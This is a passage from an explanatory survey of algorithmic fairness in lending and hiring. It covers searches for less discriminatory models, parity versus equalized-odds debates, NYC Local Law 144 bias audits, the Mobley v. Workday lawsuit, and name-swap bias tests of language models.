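They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But with full information about the population, a company could efficiently get as close to the minimum as it liked. A court could account for this by requiring an alternative to be better by a meaningful amount.

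Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on the Adult income data. They trained up to 100 versions of a model, changing only the sample of training records or the random starting point, and chose the version with the smallest gap on a separate set of data. They then compared that version with the average one on new data:

| Model | What varied | Gap in selection rates | Usefulness (U) | Chosen version truly had the smallest gap |
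|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% of searches |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Starting point | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

For the random forest, the search both narrowed the gap and improved performance slightly. None of the searches significantly reduced the gap on the German credit dataset, which was much smaller and had little gap to begin with.

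The last column matters in court because a company that searches honestly will often reject a version that later turns out to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues therefore doubt that judges should punish a company for rejecting it.

Plaintiffs have the advantage of looking for alternatives after seeing how the company's model treated real applicants. With enough freedom in choosing a rule, they can always find one that looks perfect on past records. For example, a rule could select exactly the qualified people in the company's old data and everyone in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the first set and equal selection rates on the second, but no business could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a court can reasonably expect it to perform on future applicants, which leaves room for judgement.

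A company also needs to know when it may stop training new models. Hays and colleagues treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the company continues as long as another model is likely to narrow the gap by enough to justify the effort. With their statistical test, the company could show that it had searched sufficiently without proving that no better model exists.

### A search that can also rule alternatives out

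*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents an exhaustive search of models that score people by a weighted sum of their characteristics. The search looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups among those that neither reject more good borrowers nor approve more defaulters than the lender's model. If it finds no alternative with a smaller gap, the lender has evidence that it could not have done better with a model of this type.

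The study included 18 audits, covering three datasets, two types of lender's model and three sets of market conditions. In one audit, on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The alternative also rejected slightly fewer good borrowers overall (50.9% instead of 52.3%) and approved fewer defaulters (8.6% instead of 9.6%). When the repayment rate in the market changed, the gap fell only to 9.5 points.

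Gillis and colleagues measured these gaps by comparing the shares of good borrowers whom the model rejected in each group, which is a measure of equal opportunity rather than of selection rates. The FICO groups were people with and without much credit history, not racial groups. The method can also minimize gaps in approval rates, but the experiments did not test that.

The search narrowed the gap in all 18 audits, and the improvement held on new data in 15 of them. For random forests on the German credit data, the search could narrow the gap only by approving more defaulters, and Gillis and colleagues concluded that no acceptable alternative of this type existed in that case.

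### What lenders actually do

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test their models. Most described searching for a fairer model by removing one input, retraining and checking whether the gap between groups shrinks, which is much simpler than the searches researchers propose. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

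Fear of disparate treatment explains part of the difference. Many lenders do not let the people who build models see borrowers' race or sex, or even the results of the disparate impact tests. One engineer said developers would learn only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its developers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information.

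Business managers usually made the final decision, and many accepted almost no loss of performance. Some participants thought this was inconsistent, because the same lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it.

### How the law has changed the incentive to search

Lenders told the interviewers that they searched mainly because of regulators' examinations, which happen whether or not anyone has complained, and that lawsuits worried them less. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

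Lenders had documented their searches because of the examinations, and that motive is now weaker. By June 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Borrowers can still sue, because the change does not settle what the Act itself means, and courts have consistently read it to cover disparate impact.

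Employers never faced routine examinations, because the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. Since the EEOC stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, the main federal risk has come from private lawsuits. A rejected applicant can still win by identifying a better model, but would need access to the employer's model and data, and probably an expert to do the search. Black, Koepke and colleagues hoped federal agencies would announce a duty to search for better models, but the agencies have moved away from imposing one. For now, the duty would have to come from the courts, Congress or the states.

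A search can also create risks. One lawyer told the interviewers that a company might increase its liability by testing when the law does not require it. A plaintiff could use the company's records to help prove that it knew of a disparity and of a better model. If the company adopts that model, the same records could support a claim that it acted because of race. Federal agencies still enforce the ban on disparate treatment.

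A company still has reason to search if it expects private or state lawsuits, or if a search might find a more accurate model, as it did with the random forests. *The Fair Lending Model* describes practice just before the federal changes, so it cannot show how many lenders have since cut back. The closest comparison in the interviews is insurance, where one vendor had seen no regular testing for bias and expected none unless insurers "have to be required to do it".

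## When equal selection rates are the right criterion

A company looking for a less discriminatory model has to decide which gap between groups to narrow. Critics of demographic parity argue that groups often differ in ways that properly affect the decision, so their selection rates should differ too. Defenders reply that the records of those differences may be biased, or that the decision-maker should not hold the differences against people.

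### How equal rates can hide unfair choices

Dwork and colleagues give three examples of systems that satisfy demographic parity but treat people unfairly.

An organisation can choose the wrong members of a group through ignorance. Suppose schools steer the most talented students in group B towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, but do the reverse in group A. A firm that hires finance graduates at equal rates from both groups will then hire group A's most talented students but group B's less talented ones.

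An employer might also deliberately hire unqualified people from group B so that it can later cite their failure as a reason not to hire from that group. In a milder version, a firm that expects an audit interviews enough minority candidates to pass but does not look for the strongest ones.

Equal selection rates across groups do not guarantee equal rates across their subgroups. An employer could hire women and men at the same rate while rejecting every woman over 50.

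The first two examples are good reasons to look beyond selection rates. An employer could select 500 people from each group, all of them qualified in group A and none of them in group B. The disparate impact ratio would be 1, but the employer would fail equalized odds because the true positive rate in group B would be zero. Equalized odds can also miss the exclusion of a subgroup. If 80% of qualified women are under 50, an employer that selects every qualified woman under 50 and no older women has a true positive rate of 80% for women, which can match the rate for men.

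Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) reply in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that the interview example depends on where the auditor measures. If the firm interviews weak minority candidates and then hires only white candidates, the discrimination shows up in the hiring rates. This answers the milder version but not the original, in which the employer does hire people from group B and expects them to fail.

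Dwork and colleagues do not reject parity altogether. In another of their examples, group B is a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of group A. A lender advertises a good loan to people with high scores and a worse loan to people with low scores. To avoid group B, the lender could replace the second advertisement with a hostile message. This would drive away 90% of group B but only 10% of group A, while still treating people with similar scores alike. Demographic parity would prevent this by requiring the lender to show each advertisement to equal shares of both groups.

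For such cases they propose "fair affirmative action", which requires equal selection rates and still treats similar people similarly within each group, but relaxes that rule between groups. One justification they mention is that some people had fewer resources to develop their potential, so measured differences may not reflect it. On that view, the strongest members of group B resemble the strongest members of group A, even if they score lower.

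Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that under mild assumptions, the most accurate way to adjust a model's predictions for parity violates a strict version of individual fairness, unless the predictions already satisfied parity. The strict version forbids giving two people with the same qualifications different results because they belong to different groups. A looser version, which tolerates a limited difference between their results, can be compatible with parity.

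### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. They also argue that equalized odds gives employers more reason to collect better information about groups for which their predictions are poor, because a more accurate tool can satisfy it more easily. Under demographic parity, an employer with little data on group B could still pass by selecting qualified people from group A and almost random people from group B at the same rate.

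Both arguments assume that the recorded outcome is the true one. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group are truly qualified, but past recruiters recorded 200 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. A tool that predicts the record perfectly would have these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded as qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Selected | 500 | 300 |
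| True positive rate according to the record | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate according to the record | 0% | 0% |
| Share of truly qualified people selected | 100% | 60% |

The tool appears to satisfy equalized odds but rejects 40% of the qualified people in group B, a problem visible in the selection-rate ratio of 0.6.

The errors matter here because they fall on one group. If recruiters had overlooked 40% of the qualified people in both groups, the tool would select 300 people from each. The employer would lose good applicants, but neither group would be at a disadvantage.

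Equal selection rates would only partly repair the damage. To select 500 people from group B, the employer has to add 200 of the 700 whom recruiters recorded as unqualified. If the tool cannot identify which of them the recruiters overlooked, the employer would have to choose at random, adding about 57 qualified people and 143 unqualified ones. It would then select 71% of the qualified people in group B, up from 60% but still below the 100% in group A. That share would be higher if the overlooked people scored higher than the rest.

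If the record were correct, all 200 of the added people would be unqualified. The data would look the same either way, so the employer cannot tell from the recorded outcomes alone whether they are correct. It needs outside evidence, such as a new assessment of some rejected applicants by assessors who do not know which group each applicant belongs to.

### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different assumptions. They distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know from what it can observe. For example, a college may care about applicants' determination but can observe only their answers to a survey about it.

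The "what you see is what you get" assumption holds that observations are essentially accurate. For college admissions, this means that test scores and school grades, suitably combined, show how well each applicant is likely to do. A college can then provably be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. Forcing equal results across groups would be unfair to applicants in the stronger group.

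The alternative assumption, "we're all equal", is that the qualities that matter are distributed almost equally across groups, so any large difference in the records comes from how people measured those qualities. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students. They prove that, under this assumption, equalizing results between groups avoids discrimination, whereas treating people with similar records similarly passes on the bias in the records.

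The argument is about demographic parity and individual fairness, but it also applies to equalized odds because equalized odds relies on recorded outcomes too. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about arrest records, which can differ between two groups that reoffend at the same rate. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) likewise attributes the disagreement to these assumptions, not to a choice between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups.

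The two assumptions leave out a likely case, in which the groups differ but the record exaggerates the difference. Suppose group B has 400 qualified people but the record shows only 300. A perfect predictor of the record would miss a quarter of the group's qualified people. Selecting 500 people from each group would include at least 100 unqualified people from group B. A perfect predictor of true qualifications would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.8. Friedler and colleagues recognise that bias can add to a real difference, but note that people who suspect biased records often assume the groups are equal because nobody can observe the true difference.

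"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. A college might accept that groups differ in preparation but decide not to count differences caused by factors such as the quality of neighbourhood schools. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who asks at what point in a person's life society should equalize opportunities and start holding people responsible for their own choices and effort. A university that selects 18-year-olds for their potential has a reason to discount unequal schooling. A hospital hiring surgeons has much less reason to, because a surgeon who lacks skills can harm patients, even if the surgeon was unfairly denied the chance to learn them.

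The moral version therefore supports equal selection rates most strongly early in life and for opportunities that develop ability, such as education and training. The factual version supports them wherever there is good evidence that the records understate one group's qualifications. Even then, the factual version has to be true of the applicants, not just of the population, because job applicants are rarely typical of their groups.

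### Objections to all group criteria

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to equal selection rates even when the data are accurate, and to equalized odds for the same reason. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It applies one standard to everyone, but approval rates will differ if a larger share of one group meets it. The groups' true positive and false positive rates will usually differ too. All these rates depend on people far from the threshold, so a gap does not show that the lender set a higher standard for one group.

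"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks similarly. This can require using group membership. A woman usually poses a lower risk of future violence than a man with a similar criminal record, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk for women. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women.

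The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). People in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair, since it uses the best possible evidence about each person's coin and ignores which room they are in. But if one room has more coins biased towards heads, the predictor violates demographic parity, equalized odds and most other statistical criteria. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within each group could be necessary for fairness.

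The coin example shows convincingly that fairness doesn't always require equal rates. But it assumes the labels on the coins are correct, while employers and lenders have to rely on evidence that may be worse for one group. If someone had wrongly lowered the labels in one room, the gap in predictions between the rooms would be a useful clue to the error.

A calibration check can also miss discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If white and minority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the bank's scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. An auditor who compared approval rates would probably notice a gap and could ask why the bank ignored such obvious information.

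Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased outcome records are a serious problem with "no easy solution". They suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to bias, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor drug offences. That is possible in criminal justice, but an employer whose only record is past recruiters' ratings may have no better outcome to predict.

### Criteria that preserve existing bias

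Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell dispute the perfect-predictor objection in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a criterion "bias preserving" if a tool that reproduces the recorded outcomes without error always satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues count this property as an advantage of equalized odds, but Wachter and colleagues treat it as a warning because such a tool will also reproduce any discrimination in those outcomes.

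By their count, 13 of the 20 criteria in a well-known review are bias preserving, including equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute. They call the others "bias transforming", and demographic parity is one of these because its users must decide which differences between groups a system should show, instead of accepting those already in the data.

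Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to predict grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. The algorithm fitted predictions to each school's past results, so it marked down strong students at schools that had done badly before. Black, Asian and minority ethnic students were more likely to lose out. After a public outcry, officials raised marks to match teachers' predictions. They point out that this removed the error for individual students but did not change the unequal schooling underlying schools' past results.

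They want to keep bias-preserving criteria. When the true outcome is known exactly, as with a biopsy result, these criteria can show whether a tool has added new errors. They also recommend using these criteria to diagnose problems in a system, even where they would not use them to make decisions.

### The argument from EU law

Wachter and colleagues argue that bias-preserving criteria create a legal risk in the European Union. EU law forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for a job, for example, disadvantages women. Once a claimant shows the disadvantage, the organisation must prove that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Unequal results therefore don't decide a case by themselves, and the same is true under the US disparate impact doctrine.

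In their reading, the law aims at substantive equality, which means removing the effects of past disadvantage as well as applying the same rules to everyone. From this they draw two conclusions about an employer whose model satisfies equalized odds:

- A claimant could establish an initial case by showing significant historical inequality in that kind of decision, since an accurate model would tend to repeat it.
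- The employer might then be unable to prove that its approach was necessary, because a bias-transforming criterion could have served the same aim with less harm.

They stress that bias-preserving criteria remain legal if the employer can justify using them.

The argument about necessity is stronger than the one about the initial case. A court examines the effects of the disputed practice, and an employer's model may have a small gap in selection rates even in a field with a long history of discrimination. The claimant would do better to rely on the model's own selection rates. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) also cautions that EU law does not supply explicit rules that a fairness metric could encode.

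European courts have not used one consistent measure of disadvantage. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by the same three researchers, finds that some judgments in effect compare groups' rates, while others ask whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lost out. The two tests agree when the groups are the same size, as in many early cases about women and men, but they can disagree sharply when one group is a minority. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black employees are only half of those harmed, so the majority test finds no discrimination, although the decision harmed 100% of one group and 10% of the other. The researchers urge courts to compare rates instead, since the majority test gives minorities less protection simply because there are fewer of them.

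### Conditional demographic parity

Between demographic parity and equalized odds there are many intermediate criteria, which allow selection rates to differ for some reasons but not for others. Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates among people who share a chosen characteristic R:

P(D = 1 | G = A, R = r) = P(D = 1 | G = B, R = r), for every value r

If R is grade point average, a university must admit applicants with the same average at the same rate in every group. Wachter and colleagues note that equalized odds has this form too, with the recorded outcome as R. Choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds is therefore part of deciding which differences between people may justify unequal selection rates.

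The Berkeley admissions data of 1973 show how much depends on the answer. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* reprints the figures for six departments, whose names the university withheld. (The article gives 313 men admitted to department B. The standard version of the data has 353, the number used here.)

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
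|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 1.33 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 1.08 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 0.92 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 1.06 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 0.86 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 1.19 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 0.68 |

The overall ratio is well below four-fifths, but no department's ratio is. More than half of the men but 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, the departments would have admitted about 39% of men and 43% of women at their actual rates.

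The three researchers propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence for courts. It compares the protected group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. Across all six departments, women were 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted, a disparity of 14 percentage points. The average disparity within departments, weighted by number of applicants, is 2 points in women's favour. The researchers want judges to use such figures to see how large a disparity is, not as a pass mark. They also warn that testing every possible combination of characteristics will produce some large disparities by chance.

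*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) points out that the two criteria lead to opposite conclusions about Berkeley. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Neither shows whether something had discouraged women from applying to the less competitive departments.

Almost any selection rule can satisfy conditional parity if the condition is badly chosen. Duke Power's diploma requirement, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*, satisfies it if the condition is having a diploma, because the requirement excluded everyone without a diploma and nobody with one, regardless of race. More generally, any model that does not use group membership satisfies conditional parity if R includes all the information the model uses.

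Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of conditions can be "highly political" and that developers may pick favourable ones. As a safeguard, they propose publishing the conditions with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can dispute them. This helps only if someone also asks whether each condition is relevant to the decision and free of the same bias. Salary, for instance, is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan, but it may reflect discrimination by employers. A bank that conditions on salary would pass on that discrimination without adding to it.

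### An index based on expected benefit

Briscoe and Gebremedhin, whose index subtracts each group's base rate from its selection rate, allow for qualifications in another way. They compare the benefit each group received with the benefit it should have received according to the record:

index = (FP_B − FN_B)/n_B − (FP_A − FN_A)/n_A

A positive value means that the tool favoured group B. The original screening tool scores 0.08 because the number of people it selected matched the number recorded as qualified in group A but exceeded it by 80 in group B. When selection rates are equal, the index always equals the difference in base rates, which is 0.2 here, so by this measure demographic parity is unfair to group A.

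They suggest using the index with the disparate impact ratio to decide where to act. If the ratio is far from 1 but the index is near zero, the disparity comes from outside the algorithm, and social programmes may be the right response. If the index is also far from zero, the developer or employer should correct the algorithm. On COMPAS data, the index indicated bias against some racial groups even assuming the reoffending records were correct.

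The index usefully separates the two problems, but it has the weakness that Wachter and colleagues identify. It would be zero in the example with 200 wrongly recorded people. Errors can also cancel out. An employer that rejected all 300 qualified people in group B and selected 300 unqualified ones would score zero for that group, so the index would not detect the deliberate bad choices that Dwork and colleagues describe. The suggested limits of −0.3 and 0.3 are also loose, though Briscoe and Gebremedhin advise tightening them for tools that ought to perform well.

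### Effects over time

Selecting more people from a disadvantaged group can help or harm the group, depending on what happens to those selected. Wachter and colleagues warn that equal loan approval rates could push more members of a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy if low pay leaves them unable to repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they doubt that fairness criteria such as parity would achieve this.

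In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how a lender's choice of criterion would change a group's average credit score after one round of lending. In the model, a borrower's score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a score and default removes 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Group B has 1,000 members, and the lender approves them in order of their chance of repaying:

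| Share of group B approved | Chance of repayment among the last 200 approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 60% | 50% | +6.8 |
| 80% | 30% | −9.8 |

Without demographic parity, a lender that needs an 82% chance of repayment to break even, as in the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues, would approve only 20% of group B. Parity raises that rate to match group A's. If the lender approves 40% of group A, group B's average score rises more than it would without parity. If it approves 60%, group B's average score still rises, but less than it would without parity. If it approves 80%, parity lowers group B's average score.

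Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average score. Neither criterion is always better for the group. A lender that only maximizes profit does not lower the group's average score as long as the ratio of its loss from a default to its gain from a repayment is higher than the ratio of the borrower's score drop after a default to the score increase after a repayment. But it may lend too little, as in the first row of the table.

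The model covers a single round of lending and measures welfare only by credit scores. Its results do not transfer directly to hiring, where an unsuccessful interview usually does the applicant little harm and a job can build skills that later employers look for.

Liu and colleagues also found that fairness criteria help in more situations when scores underestimate the disadvantaged group. Suppose the 200 people in the third row have a 75% chance of repaying, not the 50% their scores predict. Approving 60% of group B would then raise its average score by 18 points instead of 6.8. A lender can check whether the scores are too low by approving some of these applicants and recording how many repay.

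## Audits of hiring systems by selection rate

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The audits report a version of the disparate impact ratio for each group, but a low ratio does not violate the audit law.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give job candidates a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the tools "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law does not apply.

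An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The audit compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that makes yes-or-no decisions, auditors calculate each group's "impact ratio" by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

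If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the scoring rate can differ greatly from the real selection rate. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 1.5 standard deviations above group A's average, it selects 6.7% of group A and 4.5% of group B, for a ratio of 0.67.

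The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies with it. Discrimination law still applies, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's version.

### How many employers comply

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices. These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell which of the other employers use a tool the law covers.

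Gerchick and colleagues searched for every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 were followed by another in 2024, even though an audit is required every year.

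The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, audits hiring systems and would gain from stricter enforcement.

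### What the published ratios show

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* contained 386 ratios, about 30 each. Of these ratios, 96% were above 0.8, which seems to give a more favourable picture, but the other 4% still amount to roughly one low ratio per report. An auditor who makes so many comparisons should expect some low ratios by chance, especially in small groups.

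The published audits may be unrepresentative. An employer that dislikes its audit results has a reason to decide that the audit requirement doesn't cover its tool, so tools with low selection-rate ratios may be missing from the public record.

Auditors did not always follow the city's formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to disagreement about which groups could be the comparison group. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits reported no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

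### Missing applicants, pooled employers and invented data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. This information was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected k, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

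k / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x) / (n + x)

For the lower limit, an auditor assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all, and for the upper limit, that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 400 applicants have no recorded group. If group A's rate stays at 50%, the true ratio could be from 0.64 to 1.21.

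With these limits, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also report the selection rate among applicants whose group is unknown. In the example, if the tool had selected 190 of these 400 applicants, at most 210 of them could be rejected members of group B, and the lowest possible ratio would rise to 0.74.

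Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. The law allows this, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit that contains little or none of its own data. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 500 applicants from each group:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Second employer | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
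| Pooled | 45% | 40% | 0.89 |

Both employers could publish the ratio of 0.89. Something similar may have happened with tools from HireVue, a hiring-software company. Audit reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained many identical figures and probably drew on the same analyses.

Auditors may use "test data" instead of data on real applicants when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores produce ratios close to 1 whatever the tool does, so nothing could be learned about the tool from that audit.

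The law does not require auditors to check whether a tool selects qualified people, so even a tool that picked applicants at random would probably get good impact ratios. An employer with a low ratio also learns nothing from the audit about whether the tool is job-related, although showing that it is job-related is the employer's main defence under the disparate impact doctrine.

### Rules in other states

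California's Civil Rights Council extended its employment regulations to automated hiring tools from October 2025. Under those regulations, whether an employer tested for bias can be evidence in a discrimination case, and employers must keep data from the tools for four years. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring. Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but postponed it before it took effect.

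*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) cites Illinois's HB 3773, which has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Mills, it prevents employers from offering their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main court case about automated hiring is against a software company, Workday, rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was turned down every time. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a disparate impact claim, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class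 Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to jointly pursue a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. The company had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge found the applicants had described a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them.

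Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin let the claims continue, and on 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal that decision, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* If a higher court agrees with Workday, the federal age claim will fail regardless of the selection rates.

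The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to certify a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. A hearing on both filings is set for 9 March 2027.

The filings show that, to calculate selection rates by age, the plaintiffs still need to know applicants' ages, which applications Workday's features scored, and which of those went forward. Workday says that the data it handed over do not include age and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates or work histories, but errors in those estimates would make the selection rates less certain. New York's audits cannot provide this evidence, because Local Law 144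 does not cover age.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the tool caused any gap. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs could compare similar jobs at employers that did and did not use a feature of the tool. If older applicants' selection rate was 70% of younger applicants' with the feature and 90% without it, the difference would suggest that the tool widened the gap. If it was 70% in both cases, the gap would probably have another cause.

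Workday says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence because the people who joined the case are those whom employers had turned down. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made about 27 million offers, so more than 90% of applications did not lead to an offer. Rejected applicants would describe similar experiences at both groups of employers even if the feature had halved older applicants' chance of an offer. A useful comparison would also include successful applicants.

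### Language models and changed names

Researchers often audit language models without real applicants. They give a model the same CV twice, changing only the name, and check whether its answer changes. The method comes from experiments in which researchers send employers invented applications. In one such experiment, the age experiment described earlier, the callback rate for older applicants was 0.74 times the rate for younger applicants.

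*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models for racial bias and 13 for gender bias, with more than 24,000 pairs of applications per model. Older models tended to favour white candidates, but every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex.

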